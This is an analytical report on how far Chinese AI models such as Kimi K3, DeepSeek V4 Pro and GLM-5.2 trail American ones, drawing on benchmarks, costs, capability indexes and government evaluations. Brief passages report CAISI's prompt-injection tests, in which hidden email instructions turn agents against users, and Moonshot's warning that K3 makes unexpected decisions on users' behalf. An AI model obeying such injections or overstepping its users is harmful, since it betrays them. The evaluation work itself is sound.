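Moonshot's choice of coding program seems to have mattered less. K3 scored 67.5 on DeepSWE in Moonshot's own program and 67.3 in the one used for the test's official leaderboard. On the private coding test, it did slightly better in Anthropic's Claude Code than in Moonshot's program. But Moonshot warned that K3's output can become very unstable in programs that don't pass its earlier reasoning back to it.

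Scores also changed between the launch post and the model card. Fable 5's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 84.6 to 88.0, which cut K3's lead from 3.7 points to 0.3. Other corrections helped K3. Its score on APEX-Agents, a test of professional work, rose from 37.6 to 41.0, which put it ahead of Sol and Opus 4.8.

### Comparing models at equal cost

K3 earned all its scores at maximum effort, the setting at which it reasons longest. thezvi objected that it typically used many more tokens than Fable 5 or Sol did in similar tests. Moonshot's table also lists those two at maximum effort, so K3 had no advantage from a higher setting. But two models at maximum effort can use very different numbers of tokens, so cost is a fairer basis for comparison.

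Artificial Analysis publishes the average cost of running each model on one task from its index. The costs below come from *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, except Opus 4.8's, which comes from The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*. The index scores for Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 date from June.

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Index score | Cost per task |
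|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $50 | 60 | $2.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $30 | 59 | $1.04 |
| Kimi K3 | $15 | 57 | $0.95 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $25 | 56 | $1.80 |
| GLM-5.2 | $4.40 | 51 | $0.47 |

These figures give a rough idea of how many more tokens K3 used than Fable 5 and Sol. Moonshot charges 30% of Anthropic's price for Fable 5, for both input and output, but K3 cost 35% as much per task, so it used about 15% more tokens. Moonshot charges 50% to 60% of OpenAI's price for Sol, but K3 cost 91% as much per task, so it used roughly 1.5 to 1.8 times as many tokens. thezvi's objection therefore applies to Sol but barely to Fable 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives Sol's cost as $1.54. If that is right, K3 used at most about a quarter more tokens than Sol.

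K3 and Sol each cost about a dollar a task, with Sol scoring two points higher for nine cents more. Sol might have matched K3's score for less money at a lower effort setting. K3 beat Opus 4.8 by a point at about half the cost. Fable 5 scored three points higher than K3 but cost nearly three times as much. A customer could run K3 almost three times for the same price, but this helps only if they can identify the best answer, for example with software tests.

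The savings also depended on the task. On BrowseComp, K3 cost $2.03 per task, about half as much as Sol and roughly a tenth as much as the Claude models, according to arxiviq. On a set of word puzzles adapted from the *New York Times*, it placed third but cost more to run than Fable 5, according to a tester quoted by thezvi.

Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, nearly four times the $4 it had charged for its predecessor, Kimi K2.6. The Decoder concluded that Chinese companies no longer offered their best models at very low prices. Even at the higher price, Moonshot couldn't meet demand. It stopped taking new subscribers soon after the launch, and many people who wanted to try K3 waited a long time for an answer or got none.

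### The argument over America's lead

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* said that "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone." It cited K3's first place in front-end coding, its rank above Opus 4.8 in chat, and its lower price. It contrasted these with a US government estimate from April that DeepSeek's newest model was about eight months behind. Google's shares fell 4.4% in a day and Nvidia's more than 2%. Ji and Pedone's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* was more cautious, saying the gap could be closing faster than expected.

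Axios had some evidence for its claim. On most of Moonshot's tests, K3 beat Opus 4.8, which was Anthropic's flagship until Fable 5 came out on 9 June. By those tests, the public frontier had passed K3's level only five or six weeks earlier. But thezvi judged K3 to be solidly behind Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April. By that judgment, K3 was more than three months behind if unreleased models count.

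Several commentators thought even the comparison with public models made K3 look better than it was. Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who writes about AI, called K3 very good but roughly what he would have expected from a Chinese model by then. He complained that people were drawing conclusions from Arena scores and "fairly saturated benchmarks" instead of testing K3 on very hard problems. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI at the White House before joining OpenAI, found K3 about as good at agentic coding as the best public models of early 2026. thezvi, who collected these reactions, put K3 at least four months behind the best closed models and probably six. He also cited a preliminary ECI estimate that placed K3 exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models.

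A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can hardly distinguish them. On GPQA Diamond, K3, Fable 5, Sol and the older GPT-5.5 all scored between 92.6% and 94.1%. On HLE without tools, where there was more room to improve, Fable 5 was almost ten points ahead of K3. This supports Mollick, but not every test K3 led was saturated. Its scores of 42.0 on SWE-Marathon and 30.8 on AutomationBench were the highest in Moonshot's table but far from the maximum.

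Early users' reports were just as mixed. One user gave three models a hard machine-learning design problem. K3's solution was complicated and didn't work, the Pro version of GPT-5.6 produced a complicated one that did, and Fable 5's was simpler and worked. Another user found K3 far better than either American model at building 3D scenes in a browser. Moonshot AI acknowledged "a noticeable gap in user experience" compared with Fable 5 and Sol, and warned that K3 sometimes made unexpected decisions on the user's behalf.

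In Interconnects, Lambert argued that K3 was "a true frontier model". He saw R1 as the work of a lab that had adopted one new method very quickly. With K3, in his view, Moonshot had improved its data, algorithms, architecture and training environments all at once, with far less money than its American rivals. He ranked Moonshot third among all labs by its best public model, ahead of xAI, Meta and Google. He thought distillation had played at most a small part, and that after K3 people should think it more likely that a Chinese lab would one day lead outright.

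Lambert and thezvi disagreed less than their conclusions suggest. Lambert put the gap at three to five months, which overlaps with thezvi's estimate of four months or more. They differed mainly over what counts as being at the frontier. K3 was clearly in the small group of models competing for first place, as Lambert said, but front-end coding was the only broad area where it had passed the best public models by a wide margin. Lambert also conceded that catching up costs less than inventing the next method, so Moonshot's results on a limited budget don't show that it could have invented that method for the same money.

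Some of these people had an interest in the outcome. Lambert has built open models and warned that many commentators had reasons to play down the best ones. Ball worked for a company that sells closed models. But one of the most enthusiastic reactions also came from OpenAI, where an employee who posts as roon wrote that K3 was "at least on par with the modern public frontier models", though he expected people to find it somewhat less useful in practice than its scores suggested.

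Axios had mentioned that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6, which could restore some of their lead. Opus 5 came out eight days after K3.

### K3 and K3.1 Pro to November

K3's chat ranking fell through the summer and autumn because newer models scored higher. It went from ninth in mid-July to eleventh a week later and twelfth in mid-August, according to 0dev's *Anthropic Dominates Arena LLM Leaderboard as Chinese Models Maintain Strong Positions* (2026), and was 22nd by late November. Its score hardly changed over those four months, but its distance from first place grew from 21 points to about 39.

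Competition in front-end coding also increased. In September alone, Arena added Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to the front-end board. It added Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October and put it on the agent board a day later. Moonshot did not regain first place in the weeks of 9 and 16 November, when Anthropic led both boards.

K3.1 Pro also did badly in a teamwork test described in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026). In one scenario, several teammates must choose a landing zone for a jet, and each has information that the others lack. K3.1 Pro correctly ruled out one zone because it knew about dangerous winds there. It then accepted a colleague's recommendation of another zone without asking what the crew there had reported, and the team sent the jet to a flooded runway. When K3.1 Pro had all the facts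 itself, it chose a different zone. It failed all three runs at its default effort and all three at high effort, so more reasoning did not make up for its failure to ask, though one scenario is weak evidence of the model's overall ability.

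## How far behind the followers were on combined measures

Kimi K3 beat every other public model at building web pages but trailed several of them on hard exam questions, so its overall standing depends on how one combines the results. The same is true of the models in the earlier episodes. A model that came first on one ranking because it was better in general should also come near the top of an index that combines dozens of tests.

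### One scale for many tests

The simplest way to combine tests is to average the scores, but an average is only fair if every model was given the same tests. Models from different years often weren't, because testers drop a benchmark once the best models score close to 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by using item response theory, which Epoch AI traces to educational testing, where it is used to compare students who sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the version the ECI uses. Google DeepMind funded that research.

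Each AI model has one unknown number, its capability C. Each benchmark has two: a difficulty D, which is the capability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope α, which sets how fast scores rise around that point. The predicted score is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This gives an S-shaped curve, steep near the benchmark's difficulty and flat near 0% and 100%. The slope is steeper when all the questions are about equally hard. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that such a test separates models well near that difficulty and poorly elsewhere. A mix of easy and hard questions covers a wider range but less precisely.

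Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 136, a hard one has a difficulty of 149, and both have a slope of 0.2. A model with a capability of 142 should score 1 / (1 + e^(−1.2)), or 77%, on the easy benchmark and 1 / (1 + e^(1.4)), or 20%, on the hard one. These scores are close to those of GPT-5 mini, which Epoch AI gave an ECI of 142. It scored 78% on a mock AIME exam and 19% on the much harder FrontierMath.

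The formula can also be used in reverse to calculate a model's capability from its score. A model that took only the easy test and scored 88% has a capability of about 146, and so does a model that took only the hard test and scored 35%. Two models that share no tests can therefore be compared, as long as enough other models have taken both tests.

The difficulties and slopes are unknown in advance, so a computer estimates everything at once. It starts with every model and benchmark at the same level, compares the predicted scores with the real ones, and adjusts all the numbers to make the squared errors as small as possible. Ho and colleagues did this in a few seconds with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Only differences between C and D affect the predictions, so the scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

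Real models don't fit their curves exactly. If a model scores 90% on the easy test above and 20% on the hard one, the first result implies a capability of 147 and the second implies 142. The best single fit is about 144. A follower that has caught up on older tests but not on the hardest ones will get an in-between score like this.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't capture all of a model's abilities. For example, Claude models did better than their formula predicted on the software-repair test SWE-bench Verified and worse on a benchmark that involves images. The method also assumes that a model's results on different items are independent once its capability is accounted for, an assumption that *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls more problematic for some AI benchmarks. If a lab trains hard for coding agents,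 its models may improve on five coding tests together, and the fit would count these gains as five separate signs of general ability.

### The episodes on the ECI

The table compares each follower's model with the highest-scoring public model at its release. The 2025 scores come from Epoch AI's data at the end of that year and the 2026 scores from its June data, except for K3's, which scaling01 estimated. Epoch AI refits the index as results come in, which can move a score by about a point.

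| Follower's model | Released | ECI | Best other public model | ECI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 139.3 | o1 | 142.3 | −3 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 138.7 | o1 | 142.3 | −4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.0 | o1 | 142.3 | +2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 132.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.0 | −11 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 147.4 | o3-pro | 148.8 | −1 |
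| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 145.1 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | −5 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 150.7 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.9 | −7 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 152.7 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | −9 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 155.5 (estimate) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | −6 |

Google is the only follower here that took first place. Gemini 2.5 Pro held it until OpenAI released o3 three weeks later, and Gemini 3 Pro led for 23 days from mid-November. Both leads were within the margin of error. Grok 4 counts as a match because its deficit was also within the margin of error. R1 and Grok 3 may have matched o1, since their error ranges overlap with o1's, but K2 Thinking's range lies entirely below GPT-5 Pro's.

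The Chinese models of 2026 were more points behind the frontier than R1 had been. Epoch AI found that the frontier had risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. At that rate, R1's three-point gap corresponds to less than three months of progress, and GLM-5.2's nine-point gap to more than seven months.

Chinese models ranked higher on the Artificial Analysis index. K2 Thinking came second, behind GPT-5, according to Pandaily's *Kimi K2 Thinking Ranks No. 2 Globally, No. 1 Among Open-Source Models* (2025). K3 came third.

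The ECI can't confirm or refute K3's lead in front-end coding. Its formula needs scores between 0 and 1, so Epoch AI leaves out Arena's ratings, including K3's best result. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being excellent in its own field. The index does show that K3's lead, like those of R1 and K2 Thinking on their best tests, didn't extend to most other abilities.

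### Epoch AI's estimates in months

Epoch AI has also expressed these differences in months. It found that every model at the ECI frontier since 2023 was American and that Chinese models were seven months behind on average, with a range of four to 14 months. The data run to December 2025.

For each day, Epoch AI measured how long it had been since an American model first scored higher than the best Chinese model to date, treating scores within one point as equal. This gap grows by a day each day until a better Chinese model comes out, then drops suddenly. It peaked at 14 months in May 2024, just before a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April. According to Epoch AI's June 2026 scores, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 passed it in January 2026, nine months after o3 came out.

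Epoch AI separately measured how far open-weight models, which include nearly all the leading Chinese models, trailed the frontier. In October 2025 it reported that they had been three months behind on average since January 2023. From 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found an average gap of four months, or eight ECI points.

These gaps are much smaller than the seven months for Chinese models, partly because the method was more lenient. In the 2026 study, an open model counted as having caught up unless the closed model was better by a statistically significant amount. Requiring the open model to score higher would have raised the average gap from four months to six. The measure also includes open models from Meta and other American companies, and in mid-2024 Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was ahead of the best Chinese model. The rise from three months to four is too small to show that open models were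 falling further behind.

Mozilla also estimated that Chinese open-weight models were four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. U.S. government testers have estimated a lag of about eight months, and British government testers have estimated four to seven.

### Kimi K3's gap, backward and forward

The analyst scaling01 distinguishes two gaps. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the frontier first reached the follower's current level. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the frontier's current level, so it is a forecast. The two are equal if both sides improve at the same steady rate.

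Labs release models at intervals, so a follower's score usually falls between those of two earlier leaders. K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, between Claude Opus 4.8 (56) and Claude Fable 5 (60), which came out 49 and 37 days before it. K3 was therefore 1.2 to 1.6 months behind.

K3 had no ECI score when scaling01 wrote, a day after its release. scaling01 first estimated one from K3's Artificial Analysis score, using the close relationship between the two indexes across other models, and got 158.3. Epoch AI's first results then put K3 behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model, on FrontierMath. Using these results and some of Moonshot's own, scaling01 lowered the estimate to 155.5, with a 90% range of 153.9 to 158.2.

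That puts K3 between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI had released 161 and 133 days earlier, for a backward-looking gap of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Epoch AI's study of Chinese models counts from the day the frontier passed the follower's level, which would make the gap 4.4 months, close to the smallest in that study. The estimate is imprecise, because K3's range is wide enough that the frontier could have passed it anywhere from less than three months earlier, with GPT-5.5 Pro, to seven months earlier, with GPT-5.2 Pro.

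scaling01 also fitted trend lines to the best American and Chinese models over time, which gave gaps of 2.9 months on the Artificial Analysis index and 6.1 on the ECI. Trend lines smooth out the luck of release dates, but if K3 was a real jump for Chinese labs, a line through their older models overstates the gap.

scaling01 measured the forward-looking gap against the level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, about 161 on the ECI. Moonshot's K3 was 5.5 points lower. Moonshot had been gaining 13.8 points a year, so it would need another 4.8 months at that rate. The fitted line gives a slightly later date, 23 December 2026, which is 5.3 months after K3's release and 8.6 months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. For Z.ai the date is 31 December, 8.8 months after the announcement, with a range of 6.6 to 12.5 months. The overall trend for Chinese models is slower and doesn't reach 161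 until March 2027.

These forecasts assume that the labs keep up their pace. In late November 2026, EconoTimes reported that American limits on computing power could delay Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.5, from November to 2027 and lengthen the time between Moonshot's releases from six months to a year or more.

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. It came fourth on the Artificial Analysis index with 55 points, two more than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to 송 (2026), *키미 K3.1 프로, 오푸스 5.5보다 작업당 비용 2.8배 저렴*. In December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put its score at 46 to 47, which was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models. The two scores probably come from different versions of the index. If so, K3's three-point gap to first place in July isn't comparable with K3.1 Pro's gap in December.

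EconoTimes also cites a newer measure, the Progress Index, on which K3.1 Pro took 93 days to match an American closed model. Amazon's Ergo took 177 days to match Fable 5. An American lab can therefore be further behind than a Chinese one, at least when the two are measured against different models.

### Why the two indexes disagree

K3 was about a month and a half behind on the Artificial Analysis index and around five months behind on the ECI. The estimates differ mostly because the indexes reward different abilities. The Artificial Analysis index gave most of its weight to agent work and short coding problems, where K3 was strong. On the ECI, hard tests such as FrontierMath distinguish the best models better than tests those models have nearly mastered. K3's Artificial Analysis score had implied an ECI almost three points higher than scaling01 then calculated from individual tests, a difference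 of more than two months of progress at 14 points a year.

scaling01 prefers the ECI as a measure of general ability. That seems right in principle, but this particular ECI estimate came from a short list of tests, most of them exam-style questions, mathematics or chess puzzles. Only two involved agent work. A fuller set could move K3 up or down. A company choosing a coding agent would still learn more from the Artificial Analysis index.

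Another difference is that Artificial Analysis scores can't go above 100, while the ECI has no maximum. As models approach the top of a bounded scale, the same improvement in capability adds fewer points. On the invented benchmarks above, models with capabilities of 150 and 155 would be less than four points apart on the easy test and 22 apart on the hard one. This effect hardly changes K3's gap, because scores of 56 to 60 are near the middle of the scale.

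Bounded scores matter more for claims about long-term trends. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Chinese models' shortfall shrank from 9% in May to 6% in June. Part of such a decline can occur because the leaders have little room left to improve on the tests. But after scaling01 corrected the Artificial Analysis scores for compression, Moonshot and Z.ai had still improved faster at their peak than the American labs. If the trends continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on the ECI.

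### Counting unreleased models

All these gaps compare models that the public could use. When K3 came out, RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence company, pointed out that the rankings K3 had climbed excluded Mythos. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview, though possibly not the final version, from 24 February 2026. The company announced it on 7 April, for selected organisations only.

According to the online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic measured the model on its own version of the index, which combines internal and public tests. scaling01 converted the result to about 161 on Epoch AI's scale, with a range of 158 to 166.

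Counting Mythos Preview changes K3's backward-looking gap a lot on one index and very little on the other. The figures below measure that gap from the day the frontier passed K3's level to the day K3 was released. They are based on the assumption that Mythos Preview would have scored at least as well as Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index. This is likely if Fable 5 is a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview, as scaling01 suspects.

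| Models that count | Artificial Analysis index | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Public models only | 1.2 months | 4.4 months |
| Mythos Preview from its announcement | 3.3 months | 4.4 months |
| Mythos Preview from its first internal use | 4.7 months | 4.7 months |

On the ECI, the public GPT-5.4 Pro had already passed K3's level in March, so including Mythos Preview makes almost no difference to K3's gap. On the Artificial Analysis index, no public model passed K3's level until Fable 5 in June. K3's gap on that index is very small partly because Anthropic held back a stronger model in the spring.

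Counting Mythos Preview makes a bigger difference for followers that released models in April. GLM-5.1 came out the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, seven ECI points behind the best public model and about ten behind Mythos Preview. Sixteen days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores about the same as Mythos Preview on the ECI. The ECI doesn't capture all of Anthropic's advantage, however. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software-repair test, Mythos Preview's reported score was 19 points higher than GPT-5.5's.

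scaling01 argued that American labs were holding back still stronger models in July and that nobody would have spoken of catching up if Anthropic and OpenAI had released Fable 5.1 and GPT-6. That was partly right about Anthropic, whose Opus 5 took K3's first place in front-end coding within days. It looks weaker for OpenAI, given that GPT-6 Astra scored below K3.1 Pro on the Artificial Analysis index in October.

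Followers also have unreleased models. Moonshot must have had a working K3 before releasing it on 16 July, so the 142 days from Anthropic's first internal use of Mythos Preview to that release overstate Moonshot's lag. Anthropic used its model internally for 42 days before announcing it. If Moonshot did the same with K3, the gap between the two models' first internal use was 100 days, the same as the gap between their announcements.

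Followers have usually had less reason to delay releases, since releasing early gains them users and attention. scaling01 thinks that American labs' more thorough safety testing could add another month to the real gap. Followers may be starting to hold models back too. EconoTimes reported in December on a document attributed to DeepSeek that sorts models into three release tiers, depending on how they compare with the strongest open-weight model and with the global frontier. If DeepSeek follows such a policy, its best public model will no longer be a reliable guide to the best model it has built.

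## What independent tests found

By DeepSeek's own figures, its V4 Pro model of April 2026 was about two months behind the best American models. US government testers put it about eight months behind. The testers reproduced DeepSeek's score on a science exam, so the disagreement came mainly from which tests each side chose.

The testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the standards agency of the US Commerce Department. Britain's counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Both can test open-weight models without the developers' help.

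### DeepSeek's 2025 models and Kimi K2 Thinking

In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared R1, its update R1-0528 and the newer V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. V3.1 was the best of the three DeepSeek models, but the best American model beat it on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and computer security, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks.

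The strongest American models in the comparison, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, came out months after R1, so these results don't undermine R1's match with o1 in January. A better check is to compare CAISI's scores for R1, published by NIST, with DeepSeek's own. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 72.6%, close to the 71.5% DeepSeek reported. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, it scored 25.4%, about half the 49.2% DeepSeek reported.

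CAISI's scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its scaffold, prompts and token limits. R1 had little training as an agent, so an unfamiliar scaffold may have lowered its score more than it would for most models. CAISI did not test o1, so R1's tie with o1 on software repair remains unconfirmed.

CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the month Moonshot released it.

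| Test | K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (security) | 50.5% | 36.7% | 65.6% | 66.7% |
| Cybench (security) | 40.0% | 40.0% | 73.5% | 46.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 56.2% | 54.8% | 63.0% | 66.7% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 83.8% | 79.3% | 86.9% | 78.8% |
| SMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 93.1% | 86.2% | 91.8% | 82.2% |
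| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 84.3% | 77.6% | 91.9% | 66.7% |

NIST called K2 Thinking a modest improvement on V3.1. That is a little harsh, since the model gained 14 points on one security test and about 7 on each of the mathematics tests. It also came first on SMT 2025, though it led GPT-5 by less than one of the 58 problems.

Moonshot had claimed that K2 Thinking ranked first at answering questions using a search engine. CAISI didn't test web search, so its results neither confirm nor refute that claim. They show that the model's skill with search tools did not carry over to all agent work. K2 Thinking easily beat Opus 4 at mathematics and science but lost to it on all three agent tests.

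### DeepSeek V4 Pro on public and private tests

V4 Pro was DeepSeek's most anticipated model since R1. When the V4 family launched, Willison described it in *110 posts tagged “ai-in-china”* as "almost on the frontier, a fraction of the price". DeepSeek's technical report put V4 Pro roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then about two months old.

CAISI (2026) ran V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains. It used DeepSeek's recommended settings and gave every model the same scaffold and token budget. Two of the benchmarks, PortBench and the "semi-private" set of ARC-AGI-2, were held out. In PortBench, which CAISI wrote and has kept private, a model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. ARC-AGI-2 consists of coloured-grid puzzles, and only a few outside parties may have seen its semi-private set.

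| Test | Questions | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | V4 Pro's deficit to GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | Private | 44% | 60% | 78% | 34 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Semi-private | 46% | 63% | 79% | 33 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (security) | Public | 32% | 46% | 71% | 39 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | Public | 74% | 79% | 81% | 7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Public | 90% | 91% | 96% | 6 |
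| FrontierScience (science) | Public | 74% | 72% | 79% | 5 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 97% | 92% | 100% | 3 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 96% | 94% | 99% | 3 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Public | 96% | 95% | 96% | 0 |

V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5, which came out the same month, by an average of 34 points on the two held-out benchmarks and 9 on the seven public ones. V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 16 and 17 points on the held-out benchmarks, but by only about one point on average on the public ones. It beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks, all in science and mathematics. DeepSeek's claim to have matched Opus 4.6 therefore held only in those subjects.

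V4 Pro's training data may have included some public questions or close copies of them. This is the simplest explanation, but it can't be the only one, because V4 Pro's largest deficit, 39 points, was on a public benchmark of security puzzles, CTF-Archive-Diamond. CAISI estimated the model's score on this benchmark from a sample of the puzzles.

The three public mathematics tests are too easy to separate good models, since every score in the table is above 90%. But that doesn't explain the small gap on FrontierScience. GPT-5.5 scored 79% on both FrontierScience and ARC-AGI-2, so its lead could have been as large on either test, yet V4 Pro was 5 points behind on FrontierScience and 33 behind on ARC-AGI-2.

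DeepSeek's report didn't feature any of the three tests on which V4 Pro did worst. A developer tends to report the tests it has worked towards, and it may also leave out those on which its model does badly. Either habit would produce this pattern, and CAISI's table isn't enough to tell them apart.

V4 Pro's 46% on ARC-AGI-2 was still a large advance. In March 2026, a month before the model's release, Chinese models had scored 12% or less. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because CAISI averages over tasks differently from the official scoring, but the gap is too large for that to explain much of it.

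CAISI converted these scores to a lag in months by fitting a statistical model of the same family as the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). V4 Pro scored 800 points, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each with a margin of error of just under 30. A 200-point lead means roughly three times the odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro's score was similar to GPT-5's, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

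### Whether to trust an interested government

CAISI works for a government that would like its tests to show American AI ahead. In the release accompanying the 2025 evaluation, NIST quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying that "American AI dominates" and described CAISI as part of an effort to advance American leadership in AI. CAISI wrote PortBench and keeps it private, which makes the benchmark useful but worsens the conflict of interest, because neither DeepSeek nor anyone else outside CAISI can rerun it.

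Outsiders can still check most of the evidence. Seven of the nine benchmarks are public, and so are V4 Pro's weights. CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks before it saw the results, and it published the scores on which V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6. When it later tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, it used a special prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics questions, because scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. This suggests that CAISI was not trying to make the gap look wide.

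Better still, a private research group reached nearly the same result. Epoch AI gave V4 Pro an ECI of 149.7, and GPT-5 has 150.0.

The choice and weighting of tests are open to argument. CAISI gives each of its five domains equal weight, so a single abstract reasoning test counts for as much as three mathematics tests combined. V4 Pro did badly on the reasoning test and well on the mathematics tests. Someone who cared mainly about science and mathematics could use the same table to put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6. The eight-month figure fairly summarizes a broad set of abilities, but it gives a good deal of weight to those where DeepSeek was weakest.

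### GLM-5.2 and Z.ai's coding claim

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came second on Arena's coding board in June 2026, and Z.ai placed its coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 when the models use similar numbers of tokens. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it was probably the best open-weight model at its release, both in coding and overall, but did not support Z.ai's comparison with Claude.

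| Test | GLM-5.2 | V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | 41.7% | 43.8% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.3% | 73.6% | 87.1% | 81.0% | 89.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | 91.4% | 90.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| SMT 2025 | 97.8% | 95.7% | 95.7% | 98.7% | 95.0% |

On PortBench, GLM-5.2 was 19 points behind Opus 4.8 and about as far behind the older Opus 4.6. The standard error on its score is 4.5 points, far too small to explain the gap. GLM-5.2 did no better than V4 Pro, although Z.ai had made long programming jobs its priority. In science and mathematics, GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 were close. GLM-5.2 was slightly ahead on three of the five tests, but 2 points behind on one mathematics test and 5 points behind on FrontierScience.

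CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months old. CAISI had earlier put V4 Pro eight months behind the frontier. Some of the two-month improvement may come from a change in the tests, because the new set left out abstract reasoning, one of V4 Pro's worst domains.

CAISI also measured how easily someone can make a model act against its user, for example by hiding malicious instructions in an email it reads. In 2025, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model followed such instructions 12 times as often as agents built on American models. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI's automated search for new attacks succeeded sooner against GLM-5.2 than against the closed American models, but GLM-5.2 was still clearly more resistant than earlier Chinese models, an improvement that had not shown up in any public ranking.

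### Kimi K3 and research-level mathematics

The expert-level problems in Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, still test the best models' mathematical ability, which high-school and university competitions no longer do well. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reported that Kimi K3 solved only about 39% of Tier 4, while some models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored close to 90%.

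The gap on FrontierMath was about 50 points, in the same month that K3 ranked first in the world at building web pages. The result contradicts the popular conclusion that K3 had erased America's lead, but not any claim by Moonshot, which had left FrontierMath out of its 35 launch scores. Much like V4 Pro in April, K3 scored near the leaders on familiar exams but far below them on a test where the leaders still had room to improve.

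### Security tests by the British and American institutes

Governments test models' computer-security skills more closely than any others, because a model that can break into systems is dangerous if misused. Anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and its developer can't withdraw it. Defenders therefore have until open models catch up with closed ones to prepare.

In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro with earlier closed models on two tests. The first was a set of 70 separate tasks at four levels of difficulty, from problems for technically minded novices to problems for specialists with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task. The second was "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A model must complete 32 steps to take over the network,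 which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| Model | On the 70 tasks | On the simulated network |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | As far as Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Level with Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Not as far as Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

UK AISI summarized these results as a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The new range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4 Pro. V4 Pro did worse on the network test than a model seven months older that had not been at the frontier in security, so its lag there was more than seven months.

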